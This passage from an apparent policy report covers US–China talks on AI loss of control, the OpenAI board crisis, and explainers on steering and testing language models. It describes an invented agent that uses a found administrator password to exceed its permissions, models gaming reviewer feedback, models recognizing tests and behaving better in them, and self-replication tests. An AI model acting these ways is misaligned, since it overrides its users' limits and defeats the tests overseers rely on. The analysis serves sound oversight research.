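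*Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security studies center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, confirms that Chinese writing on AI had no established definition of the term. The glossary distinguishes two aspects: a system stops working according to rules or human wishes, and people lose the ability to manage it. These closely match the two conditions in this comparison's definition, so a shared definition seems achievable.

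### Concern, diplomacy or censorship

American analysts can interpret these documents as sincere concern, as diplomatic positioning, or as an extension of censorship. CSET has helped them judge by translating Chinese policy documents. In April 2024 it published a translation of basic safety requirements for generative AI services. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* includes a draft national standard on training data for generative AI, which CSET translated in November 2025. CSET noted that China had issued a final version in April 2025, but that it had not seen a full public copy. Foreign officials may therefore struggle to learn what a Chinese rule requires, let alone whether companies obey it.

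CSET also translated draft rules for ethics reviews of AI research. Digital Watch's *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown's CSET* says the rules cover risks to health, dignity, the environment and public order. CSET did not need to translate the two safety frameworks because the Chinese authorities published English versions.

However, CSET's AGORA archive gives readers little help with the most relevant part of the first framework, a Chinese standards committee's warning about AI seizing control. Its entry, *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)*, marks the document as especially important or interesting, but the short summary mentions only principles, cooperation and guidelines. The entry also classes the framework as "enacted", which could lead readers to think it is law, although it is not binding.

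Murdick gave the censorship explanation in 2023, when he expected the Chinese Communist Party to distrust unpredictable language models. It explains much, since Sheehan and Singer found that China adopted its binding AI rules mainly to control politically sensitive content. But it does not explain the passages on self-replication, which is unrelated to political content.

Sheehan and Singer also took the diplomatic explanation seriously. The Chinese drafters had written that the first version was meant to promote consensus among governments, and both versions came with an official English translation. But China released the second version during its own Cybersecurity Week, not at the UN General Assembly a week later, where it promoted a different initiative. The first version had also led to Chinese technical standards. The two analysts concluded that the framework was mainly for domestic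 regulators and companies, and that Beijing "may be giving real weight" to safety talk that had been mostly symbolic.

They also suggested that censorship and loss of control are linked, because an AI that escaped human control would also escape the party's control. A government that wants to control information has an obvious reason to fear a system that nobody can control. This motive doesn't make its concern less sincere, but it does limit which solutions it would accept. An AI system that obeyed the party perfectly would satisfy the Chinese government's wish for control and could still do great harm to Chinese citizens.

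The most reliable evidence of China's sincerity will be what it makes compulsory. TC260 released a draft plan for technical standards four months after the first framework, and ten days after the second it invited organizations to help write a standard for grading risks. Rules on labeling AI-generated content took effect in 2025. A later standard requiring developers to prove they can shut down their strongest models would be much stronger evidence than an appendix of principles. The United States would not do well on this test either, since the frontier AI laws its states have passed do not require full shutdown.

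Carnegie's researchers have mostly asked different questions about China than the two centers have. Sheehan and Singer examined what Chinese regulators fear and how those fears become rules. Allen's report on DeepSeek examined how quickly Chinese companies could catch up and how chip controls might delay them. Allen's question matters more for export policy, but Carnegie's is more useful in talks because negotiators need to know what the other side wants to prevent.

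### Who would represent China

China's closest equivalent to the American and British testing institutes has been the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). In September 2025 one analyst predicted in Geopolitechs that a newer body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, would replace it as China's main organization for AI safety governance abroad, while the CAC continued to regulate AI at home. This division of work would create a practical problem, because the organization that represents China and its allies in diplomacy may not be the one that tests models or can order a company to stop an agent.

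In an emergency, the computer emergency response center that organized the second framework would be a better contact, because it routinely handles cyber incidents. The American side has a similar problem, since officials from the US testing center were due to move to the White House while responsibility for cybersecurity changed hands. Investor Stephen Wu said the real questions about the new channel were how the text defines an incident "and who sits at each end", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

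### The talks from Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments have discussed AI officially since 2024, with a long interruption.

| Date and place | What the governments did | Relevance to loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024, Geneva | Officials held the first government talks on AI | A general discussion of risks |
| November 2024, Lima | Biden and Xi agreed that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons | Covers one use of AI |
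| May 2026, Beijing | Trump and Xi agreed to start a government dialogue on AI | No specific commitment |
| September 2026, Washington | Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents | Could cover agents that act on their own |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | Xi told Trump that AI must always remain under human control | A shared aim without a method |

The Lima understanding was important but required little of either side, since neither had shown any wish to let AI launch a nuclear weapon. It covers a decision leaders make about their own forces, so it does not help if a system acts against its operators' wishes. It also does not address Jensen's concern that AI could rush leaders as they make that decision.

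Official talks then stopped for about two years, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an article in the newsletter AI Safety in China. Unofficial contacts continued, including a project on AI and international security that Tsinghua CISS has run with the Brookings Institution since 2019, according to its *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Researchers in such projects can agree on definitions without committing their governments, which would have been useful before the September summit.

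Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the planned talks one of the three most important achievements of the May summit. In a Carnegie Endowment commentary that week, Singer argued that there would never be a good time for US–China AI diplomacy, but that 2026 was much better than 2024. He thought the two countries would need to lay the foundation for a wider global conversation. Officials then planned to meet before Xi's visit to Washington in September. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) called this the first US–China dialogue on AI under Trump.

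Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research group, observed in *Before the first AI crisis* that the leaders reached no formal AI agreement in September. The leaders did agree to set up the incident channel and hold a dialogue, which would meet by November according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese foreign ministry described the dialogue's purpose as exchanging views on "risks and benefits related to AI".

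CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the leaders also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". If officials take the new term literally, the dialogue could be limited to superintelligence, which would leave out the agents that caused incidents in 2026. A written definition should therefore cover current AI agents.

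Shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command". On November 16 the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and the Chinese government objected. When Xi and Trump met three days later, Xi called for better coordination on AI safety risks, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the disputes over chips remained open. The chip rules show that Washington was willing to restrict Chinese access to computing power while it discussed safety, which is consistent with what Allen and Toner had both told Congress about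 the value of chips.

### What to discuss, withhold and check

Two pieces of CSIS testimony from 2023 apply directly to the incident channel, although the witnesses were not discussing it. Jensen said of the red phone between Washington and Moscow that text forces each side to deliberate, which favors a written channel. It would also let technicians send exact times and computer addresses, which are easy to get wrong over the telephone. Allen wanted arrangements that would survive a failure of diplomacy, which implies that a channel should add to American defenses without replacing any of them.

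Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, explained how the channel could help. OpenAI's agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. If agents did the same to sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, he wrote, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that the attack was not deliberate.

To give that assurance, a government would first have to know that the agents came from one of its own companies. It would depend on companies to monitor their agents and report quickly, so Toner's transparency proposals would support the channel as well as domestic oversight. The government would then have to tell the other side which accounts and computers the agents were using, and make the company stop them. The target could watch its own network to see whether the intrusion ended. This check would be useful because it requires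 no access to the other country's laboratories, though it would not reveal why the agents attacked.

In 2025, Toner distinguished between what thieves want from AI companies and what officials need to know. She was describing what companies could safely tell the US government, but the distinction could also help US officials decide what to withhold from China. Information about dangerous abilities would need more protection in talks with a rival, since a set of test questions on chemical weapons might help someone build such weapons. Methods for testing whether an agent obeys a shutdown command are safer to share because they reveal little about weapons or about how to train a stronger model.

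But even shutdown methods are commercially valuable. If Allen and Adamson were right that safe systems spread sooner, American help with controlling AI systems would also speed up Chinese adoption, which someone focused on competition might see as a loss. The help is probably still worthwhile, because a Chinese agent that escapes its operators could damage American networks, while American companies can respond to faster Chinese adoption by competing.

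The United States should be more cautious about giving China access to chips in exchange for safety promises. Chips are hard to recover once they reach Chinese data centers, and a promise to test models more carefully is hard to check and easy to abandon. TC260's complaint about export restrictions suggests that China may want such a trade.

### The case for a shared interest, and its limits

Supporters of cooperation argue that, unlike most subjects of rivalry, loss of control over an AI system benefits neither government. The damage may not stop at the border, and the developer's own country may suffer first. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) takes this argument furthest. The think tank wanted the September talks to define urgent safety concerns and consider sharing research, as a step toward keeping human control despite global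 competition. The paper's title raises the possibility of slowing development in both countries.

The strongest objection is that countries can all want to avoid a disaster without wanting the restraint that would prevent it. Suppose that shortening safety tests by a month improves one country's chance of leading in AI but slightly raises the risk of an accident that would harm both. That country keeps the whole benefit of the lead but bears only part of the harm. The other country faces the same choice, so both may shorten their tests even though both would be safer if neither did. An agreement could solve this only if each side could see that the other was keeping it, and neither government has offered to let the other's inspectors into its AI companies. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

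This objection is much stronger against a joint slowdown than against a channel for reporting incidents. A government that reports an escaped AI agent doesn't give up any lead, and it benefits if the report prevents retaliation. So officials could start with incident reporting and postpone talks on the speed of development until they have some way to monitor it.

However, a government that had deliberately attacked the other's networks could use the channel to blame a rogue agent, and its rival would have trouble proving otherwise. The attacker would have to admit that its companies could not control their own systems, but it might accept that embarrassment to escape retaliation. Officials could make the excuse less attractive by agreeing beforehand that the country responsible must hand over records of what the agents did and pay for the damage.

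## CSET's costly-signals paper and the OpenAI board crisis

In October 2023 CSET published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner on how governments and AI companies can make their statements believable. A government might need to convince a rival that a runaway AI agent caused an attack, for example, and a company might need to convince regulators that it will put safety before sales. The paper is mainly about governments, but a short passage on two AI companies made it famous. Toner sat on the board of one of them, OpenAI, and in November that board fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman.

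### Why cheap promises fail to inform

Suppose two companies promise to delay any model that turns out to be dangerous. One means it, and the other will release any model that sells. If neither company loses anything by making or breaking the promise, both will make it, so a regulator cannot use it to tell them apart. States face the same problem, since a state that wants peace and one that is preparing an attack will both announce peaceful intentions.

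The paper's remedy is a costly signal, which CSET defines as a statement or action that will harm the sender politically, reputationally or financially if the sender doesn't follow through. The penalty must exceed the gain from breaking the promise. If releasing a dangerous model early would earn the careless company $500 million, and breaking its promise would cost it $100 million in lost customers, it could make the promise, break it and come out $400 million ahead. If the penalty were $600 million, the company would either keep the promise or refuse to make it, and the regulator would learn something either way.

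Imbrie and colleagues took four kinds of signal from international relations scholarship. The paper's summary lists the examples below together, so dividing them between governments and companies is an interpretation.

| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Government example | Company example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | Voting for a position in an international body | Publicly committing to test its models |
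| Sunk costs | At the start | Setting up licensing or registration for algorithms | Building large testing facilities |
| Installment costs | In the future | Verifying AI systems over a long period | Running tools that account for the use of chips in its data centers |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but it can earn the money back | Joining work on AI investment standards | Investing in models that people can interpret more easily |

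Tying hands is the only kind of costly signal that penalizes the sender for breaking a promise. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), which draws on the CSET paper, notes that a sender who ties its hands loses nothing if it keeps its word. The other kinds show that the sender cares enough to spend money or give something up, but they don't guarantee what it will do next. For example, a company could build an excellent testing laboratory and ignore the results. Reducible costs are the easiest to accept and probably the least informative, since a company that cares only about profit might invest in an interpretable model because it would be easier to repair.

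A regulator therefore has to ask what a careless company would do in the same position. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), a paper on the same problem among AI developers, recommends that regulators look for signals closely associated with robust assurances of good conduct. It also describes safe development as a collective action problem, in which even a well-meaning company may be unable to adopt better practices unless its competitors do too.

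### How little of the paper concerns companies

The paper has three case studies. One covers military AI and autonomous weapons, and another covers the US government's support for "democratic AI", meaning AI that respects human rights, civil liberties and privacy. Only the third, on the release of large language models, covers companies. Soon after the crisis at OpenAI, Murdick, then CSET's director, told Axios that the authors "were primarily looking at government entities" and had also included a case on companies.

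The paper's main concern is that governments will misread one another. "Talk is cheap, but inadvertent escalation is costly to all sides," according to CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions*. Imbrie and colleagues advised officials to rehearse signals in tabletop exercises with allies and competitors. They also warned that signals can do unintended harm. A government that promotes democratic AI might alienate partners who do not share its principles, or face charges of hypocrisy when its own conduct falls short.

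The company case study compares how OpenAI and Anthropic tried to show good faith. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a "system card", a document that describes a model's risks and how the developer tested for them. Imbrie and colleagues thought the card was a less successful signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. Anthropic, by contrast, had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released a comparable product. They thought this showed that Anthropic did not want to set off the "frantic corner-cutting" that seemed to follow ChatGPT's launch.

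*Decoding Intentions* classes Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude as an installment cost because the company gave up possible revenue. It describes the motive as encouraging responsible norms in the industry, not recovering the money later through a larger market share. The criticism of OpenAI is mostly implied by the comparison and concerns the effect of the ChatGPT launch on competitors. A reader could accept all of it without believing that ChatGPT itself was dangerous.

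In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a similar account of the delay on a podcast. According to NDTV, he said the company had an early version of Claude in 2022 and feared that releasing it would start an arms race. Once another company had released a chatbot, Anthropic felt free to follow, and Claude came out in March 2023. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* quotes his estimate that "probably the world gained a few months", but Anthropic lost its lead in consumer AI.

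That is a real sacrifice, and the CSET example is stronger in hindsight than it was in 2023. But Amodei has an interest in telling the story this way. And outsiders can learn from a delay only if they know about it and can rule out ordinary reasons for it, such as an unfinished product or a shortage of chips.

OpenAI had itself sent a comparable signal in 2019, when it withheld the full version of GPT-2, an earlier language model, and released the model in stages. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* credits that decision to OpenAI's policy team under Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic two years later. A company's past restraint is therefore weak evidence about its future conduct if the people responsible for that restraint have left.

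### Altman's objection and his removal

Altman confronted Toner over the paper and said she had harmed the company, according to people who spoke to The Wall Street Journal. Toner told the board she wished she had phrased parts of it better, and explained that she had written for an academic audience. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a fellow director, said in a 2025 deposition that he had found the paper "a strange thing for her to do". He also said he had discussed her removal with Altman and had at one point supported it.

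A few weeks later Sutskever voted with Toner to remove Altman. On November 17, 2023, the board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" and that it no longer had confidence in him. Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, offered him a job leading a new research team. About 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees, including Sutskever, threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Altman returned as chief executive on November 22, and Toner, Sutskever and Tasha McCauley left the board.

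In December 2023 Toner said that a company lawyer had tried to pressure her during the crisis, which she considered an intimidation tactic (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*). In a May 2024 podcast she said that Altman had kept information from the directors for years and always had an innocent explanation. She concluded that "we just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us" (Fortune, 2024). She thought the press had greatly exaggerated the paper's importance. In her account, the problem was that after the paper was published, Altman misled other directors to try to push her off the board, when they were already seriously discussing whether to fire him.

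She repeated the main points under oath in May 2026, as a witness in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused it of abandoning its charitable mission. According to Robertson and Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, Toner testified that the firing began with Sutskever's concerns about Altman and resulted from a "pattern of behavior", not from any one action. As an example of how poorly informed the board was, she said the directors had learned from social media about the launch of ChatGPT, OpenAI's most important product (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). Toner and her co-authors later criticized the same launch.

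McCauley gave a largely similar account in her recorded testimony. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that she grouped the board's concerns into lies, resistance to oversight, and complaints from senior managers, and said that the directors "had real doubts" about what Altman told them.

OpenAI, by contrast, attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety. Its new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and announced in March 2024 that the firm had found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The company did not release a written report, so the finding is hard to check. At the trial, Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether he always told the truth, and he replied, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Lopatto (2026)). The jury sided with Altman and OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, but it was deciding Musk's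 claims, not whether the old board had been right to fire Altman.

### What the paper did and did not cause

Altman objected to the paper, and he and Sutskever discussed removing Toner. Sutskever admitted his part under oath, although the admission made his later vote to fire Altman look inconsistent.

McCauley went further, testifying that Altman had falsely told another director that she wanted Toner to leave the board, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. The board's six members were Altman, Greg Brockman, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. A majority could remove a director without notice, so Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have needed one more vote to remove Toner, and McCauley could have supplied it. If she was right, the paper contributed indirectly to Altman's firing, because his reaction to it confirmed what other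 directors already suspected.

In a comment reposted by the developer Simon Willison, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued that Altman used "an inoffensive page in a paper no one read" as a pretext for removing Toner from the board (Willison (2023)). With Toner gone, Altman would have had three of the five votes if Sutskever stayed with him, and could then have appointed friendly directors. Board members had already quarreled over who should fill vacant seats, according to a New York Times article that Willison also discussed. The vote count makes this theory plausible, but Altman could also have sincerely believed that a director should not publish criticism of her own company.

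Some people at OpenAI also suspected that Toner favored Anthropic. During the crisis, the board discussed a merger with Anthropic that might have put Amodei in charge of both companies. Sutskever testified that Toner was among its supporters, and Marketing AI Institute reports that she publicly disputed his account. At the trial she called the merger "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options" (Lopatto (2026)). Her answer fits a board urgently seeking a new chief executive, and does not show that she wrote the paper to help a competitor.

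There is little evidence that Altman lost his job over a think tank paper, and no good evidence that the directors removed him to stop a dangerous AI system. On the second point, Toner's account, which emphasizes honesty, is similar to OpenAI's, which emphasizes lost trust, though they disagree about who was to blame.

### The board as a failed signal

Altman had often reassured governments by telling them that OpenAI's board could fire him. Murdick described this arrangement to Axios as a costly signal, and added, "We will find out whether that's relevant." In the paper's terms, it was a case of tied hands, since a chief executive who misbehaved would lose his job.

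The board carried out the threat, but within five days Altman had his job back and three of the four directors who had fired him had lost their seats. They had the legal power to fire him, but they could not run the company without its staff, who sided with Altman. A signal of this kind therefore depends on whether the people who impose the penalty can make it last. In 2022, a regulator would have learned more by asking OpenAI what would happen if most employees rejected a board decision than by reading its bylaws.

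The directors also gave the public very little reason to support them. In *OpenAI #12*, a commentary on a later Wall Street Journal account, Zvi notes that much of their information came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and that they felt unable to disclose this. The directors lost a great deal by their decision, but outsiders learned almost nothing from it because they did not know the reason for it.

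Murdick thought the episode might lead officials to examine AI companies' governance more closely. He also found it "concerning" that people who wanted to release products quickly now had an edge. CSET had not taken a side in the board dispute, and he said he knew nothing of its inner workings. But his remarks were less patient than those he had made to the Senate two months earlier about superintelligence. Toner later testified to the Senate about the experience.

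### Daniels on the executive order

Daniels returned to the paper's main subject, governments, in an essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on December 15, 2023. According to its subtitle, the essay explains how governments can avoid "dangerous AI miscalculations" by making their intentions clear. CSET's *Costly signaling* (2023) summarizes the essay as a discussion of President Biden's executive order that stresses the importance of clear signals.

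The order was a stronger signal than a speech because it gave agencies deadlines and companies a duty to report. But Trump faced no obvious penalty for revoking it in January 2025, since he had not made the commitment himself. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem: a signal can accurately reveal a government's intentions when it is sent and still mislead, because the leaders or their aims may change.

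They also describe a power shift problem, in which a penalty that deters a country today may seem trivial once advanced AI has made that country much stronger. They were writing about how the United States could reassure rivals that feared for their survival, but both problems also affect promises by AI companies.

### What Anthropic's broken pledge cost

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, a month before the CSET paper. In the policy, the company promised to pause development if its models became too dangerous for its safety measures. NineTwoThree, a company blog, calls this the policy's only binding commitment and says that business customers could cite it when choosing a supplier. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and would now hold back a dangerous model only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Atlas Daily's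 *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* attributes this wording to Axios.

CSET's four categories fit this case fairly clearly, though CSET did not apply them to it. The pledge was an example of tying hands, because its main cost to Anthropic would come from breaking it. The money Anthropic had already spent on safety research and security was a sunk cost, which changing the policy did not affect. A pause would have imposed an installment cost in lost sales for as long as it lasted. Interpretability research was a reducible cost, since Anthropic could use the results in its products whether or not it kept the promise.

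Dropping the pledge therefore mostly hurt Anthropic's reputation. Critics treated the change as proof that even a cautious company would yield to competition. No regulator could fine Anthropic for it, and there is no public evidence that the company lost a significant number of customers. California's frontier AI law offers little help because it requires developers to publish a safety plan but not to promise a pause.

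Anthropic also avoided the clearest kind of broken promise by changing the policy openly instead of ignoring it when it required a pause. That is more honest, but it exposes a weakness in tied hands as a signal, because a company that can rewrite its own pledge is bound by it only as long as it wants to be.

Rising revenue makes this worse. The digital rights group CDT (2025) warned that voluntary commitments become unstable as business incentives change, and that more capable models may increase the cost of delaying a release. It cited Google, which had promised in 2023 to publish a report with every significant new public model and had not done so. When Anthropic made its pledge, investors valued the company at roughly $4 billion. A penalty that would deter a company of that size might not deter a much larger one, so a serious pledge would need a penalty that grows with revenue.

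The new policy has a reasonable defense. If Anthropic paused while less careful competitors continued, those competitors would build the most advanced models, and the world might be no safer. A promise that a company can realistically keep may also be more believable than a more ambitious one. But the new condition depends on what Anthropic believes about its own lead, which outsiders cannot easily check, so they may never know whether the company has broken its word. Anthropic could fix this by letting an independent body decide whether the condition has been met.

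Anthropic's later conduct is better evidence than either version of the pledge. On April 7, 2026, it published a 244-page system card for Mythos without releasing the model to the public, as University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes. Only around forty companies got access, though Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorized group got in the same day through a contractor. Anthropic gave up sales when its revised policy may not have required it to, the same kind of cost Imbrie and colleagues had praised in the delay of Claude. But the danger was that hackers would use Mythos, so the decision is weaker evidence of whether the company would stop work on a model that resisted correction.

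### Rivalry, miscalculation and loss of control

The CSET paper's summary names miscalculation and inadvertent escalation as the risks, and the paper does not treat loss of control separately. It presents signals as a way to keep governments from misjudging one another. Its advice to rehearse signals with rival states would make sense even if every AI system obeyed its operators perfectly. The company case study is more relevant to loss of control, since a developer that cuts corners on safety is more likely to lose control of a model, but cutting corners also makes models easier to misuse.

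Several of the signals would still help, because testing, verification and interpretable models could all reveal an AI system that acts against its developer's wishes. Outsiders also have little choice but to rely on a company's promises about models it uses only internally, and Imbrie and colleagues offered a way to judge which promises to believe.

Costly signals have a limit that matters more for loss of control than for rivalry, because they reveal only what people intend. If two governments fear each other, knowing that neither plans to attack removes much of the danger. But a company that sincerely intends to pause may still fail to, because its model behaved well in the tests meant to trigger a pause. To guard against that failure, the company would have to do more than promise restraint, such as give outside testers access to its internal models and the authority to stop their use.

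## CSET's explainers on controlling, evaluating and deploying language models

Since 2023, CSET has published explainers for policymakers and the public on how developers control language models, how they test them, and what changes when a model can take actions as well as write text. Most of the material applies to ordinary chatbots as well as frontier models.

An invented example illustrates what the explainers cover. A company tells an AI agent to finish the monthly sales report by five o'clock. The agent is denied access to one database, so it finds an administrator's password in an old email, logs in without authorization, copies the figures and delivers an accurate report on time. The company can still switch the agent off, so this is not a full loss of control, but the agent has acted against its users' intentions.

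### Steering what a model writes

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word, or part of a word, in huge amounts of text. This does not teach it to follow instructions. CSET's *How Developers Steer Language Model Outputs* gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which after only this training might answer "What is the capital of France?" with "(2 points)", as if the question came from an exam.

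Ji, Goldstein and Lohn (2023), in *Controlling Large Language Model Outputs*, described four kinds of control, beginning with the training data. A developer can remove harmful text, but the effect on a model trained on hundreds of terabytes is hard to predict. In one study they cite, filtering made a model less likely to produce harmful text but also worse on standard tests. Filtering can also remove dialects from the data. It would not have helped with the sales agent, because using a password is an ordinary office skill.

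Supervised fine-tuning is a second, smaller round of training on chosen examples of good answers. It works only as well as the examples, and according to CSET, the standard methods give developers no way to train a model to avoid especially bad outputs. A developer could include examples of agents that ask for help when they are locked out of a database. The resulting agent might ask for help with databases but still find its own way around a spending limit.

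Reinforcement learning with human feedback, which Frank discussed after Bletchley, relies on reviewers' preferences. A separate reward model learns from those preferences to score any answer, and the developer adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. For one project in 2022, OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write and label the data.

This method's weakness best explains the sales agent's behavior. Ji and colleagues warned that a badly designed process can teach a model to get positive feedback without giving people what they want. CSET added that, as outputs become more complex, models may learn to produce work that merely seems good to reviewers. A reviewer who saw only the finished sales report would prefer it to an honest message that the database was locked.

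Ji and colleagues warned that better feedback might not be enough, citing a 2022 paper by Rohin Shah and others subtitled "Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals". An agent that never encountered a locked database in training could have learned either to finish the task or to finish it within its permissions. Both goals would have produced the same behavior and earned the same scores, so the feedback could not have distinguished between them.

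Anthropic's Constitutional AI replaces many of the human judgments with a model's. The developer prompts a model to give harmful answers, has it criticize and revise them according to written principles, and trains it on the revisions. A model then ranks further answers in place of human reviewers. This is cheaper than human review, and some researchers hope that AI reviewers will eventually judge work that is too long or technical for people. A written rule against using other people's passwords could have stopped the sales agent, but only if the AI reviewer saw the steps the agent took as well as its report.

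After training, software filters can screen or rewrite a user's request, or check the model's answer before the user sees it. Ji and colleagues noted that users can get around such filters with jailbreaks. In the sales example, the request was innocent and the report contained nothing offensive, so a filter for harmful text would have let both through. The company would have needed software that compared each action with the agent's permissions.

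The 2023 primer was not designed for that problem. It covers false information, biased or toxic text, and help for malicious users, all of which involve what a model writes. It describes the control methods as "more like sledgehammers than scalpels", since a model trained to avoid violent content may refuse to summarize an R-rated film. It also notes that outsiders could hardly judge how well the methods worked, because companies published little about their most popular models. Lohn disclosed that he had been paid to test models for Meta and OpenAI, which gave him some inside knowledge.

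CSET's later explainer on steering is more useful for understanding loss of control. It warns that fine-tuning does not guarantee a model's behavior in untested situations and usually hides harmful abilities without removing them. CSET also explained that reinforcement learning works best when success is easy to measure, as in the board game Go, where a program can check who won. Software can check much of an agent's work in the same way, such as whether a program runs or a report is complete. But a developer who rewards only completion does not train the agent to respect permissions.

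### What a test can show

Because training does not guarantee good behavior, developers also need tests. The simplest kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. GPQA, for example, consists of science questions that nonexperts answer poorly even after 30 minutes of searching the internet. CSET's *Why Evaluate Large Language Models?* gives several reasons to distrust high scores. A model may have seen the questions in training, a developer may have trained it specifically for the benchmark, and the wording of the instructions can change the result. Some researchers add a random string of characters, called a canary, to a benchmark so that developers can search their training data for it and remove copies of the benchmark.

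Red-teaming is a search for failures. CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* traces the term to Cold War military simulations, in which red represented the enemy. In AI it often means writing prompts that get a model to misbehave, such as by revealing a fake credit card number at a public contest. CSET found that practices vary widely and few standards exist. In *Improving AI Red-Teaming by Systematizing Red-Teaming Reports*, Ji and Shea-Blymyer argued at the 2026 DEF CON hacker conference that red-teaming lacked scientific grounding, and that this mattered especially as testers adapted it to agents.

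Uplift studies, such as the 2025 laboratory trial with novices, might show that a model helps beginners do something they couldn't do before, or that it helps experts do something more dangerous. RAND gave participants up to 3,600 hours to plan a biological attack and found the language models of the time not significantly more useful than the internet. Differences in the participants' expertise mattered more than access to a model. CSET's *AI Safety Evaluations* uses this result to show how hard such studies are to interpret. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) nevertheless wanted safety research to focus on measuring harmful uplift.

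Their proposal would improve research on misuse, but it would not help with the sales agent, because an uplift study measures how much a model helps a person. A benchmark would show only that the agent was good at working with databases. Red-teamers might find the problem if they tested the agent on a locked database, but not if they only tried to trick it into giving harmful answers.

CSET divided evaluations into tests of the model alone ("is the model capable?") and tests in context, which measure whether it helps someone with bad intentions ("is the model useful?"). The division is clear and helps officials interpret misuse results, but it leaves out what a model tends to do when nobody wants it to misbehave. CSET's earlier evaluation explainer came closer to covering this by describing the nonprofit METR's work on whether a model could copy itself to a new server. When a model could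 not complete a difficult step, the researchers did it by hand so that they could test the remaining steps. This work measured a model's ability to copy itself rather than its tendency to do so, but a model could use that ability against its developer's wishes.

### What a pass does not prove

Suppose testers give the sales agent 100 tasks with locked databases, and it asks for help every time. An agent that misuses passwords in 3 percent of such cases would still pass all 100 tests about one time in twenty. A company that gave that agent 10,000 such tasks a day could face 300 unauthorized logins daily. More tests would reduce this uncertainty, but only if the agent behaved the same way in tests as at work.

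CSET listed "situational awareness" as a concern for future models, which might recognize a test and behave differently during it. Developers could also encourage this behavior if regulators relied on test results. CSET compared this to Volkswagen, whose cars behaved differently during emissions tests.

By February 2026, when the International AI Safety Report came out, models recognizing tests was no longer only a future concern. A model may recognize a test because the files are unusually tidy, the company has an invented name, or an administrator's password is too easy to find. If the model behaved cautiously after seeing such clues in training, it may have learned to respond to the clues.

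Suppose the sales agent misuses a password in 30 percent of real cases, but recognizes 80 percent of tests as tests and behaves well in those. Testers would see misuse in only 6 percent of tests, a fifth of the true rate. Running more tests of the same kind would make them more confident in the wrong answer. They would do better to build tests from real assignments, with the same files and interruptions, and compare the results with records of the agent's work after release.

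CSET's later explainer on evaluation draws heavily on earlier work but does not mention that models may recognize when they are being tested. It warns that good test results may not carry over to real use and that scores are only proxies for risk. Officials could take this to mean that a test is an imperfect sample of a model's behavior. Test recognition is a worse problem because it may bias the sample toward good behavior, and more strongly for more capable models.

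Other researchers also doubted that tests predict behavior. In *Safety by Measurement*, Grey and Segerie (2025) reviewed methods of evaluating AI safety and concluded that benchmarks often fail to show the most a model can do or how it will behave in use. According to the Brookings Institution's *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*, an October 2025 workshop addressed the gap between agents' abilities in controlled benchmarks and those required in real use. An earlier Stanford study that CSET helped fund found that a model can do well on some measures of reliability and badly on others, so officials should ask which kind of reliability each use requires.

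CSET's two categories leave out models' tendencies. Jensen's tests at CSIS measured one such tendency, giving escalatory advice, but a model that advises restraint may not show restraint when it can act.

### What makes a system an agent

In May 2024 CSET brought together specialists from AI companies, government, universities and research groups to discuss agents. The report that followed, by Toner, Bansemer and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, did not draw a line between agents and other systems. Instead it gave four characteristics that make a system more "agentic":

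- It pursues complex or long-term goals.
- It works in complicated, unpredictable settings.
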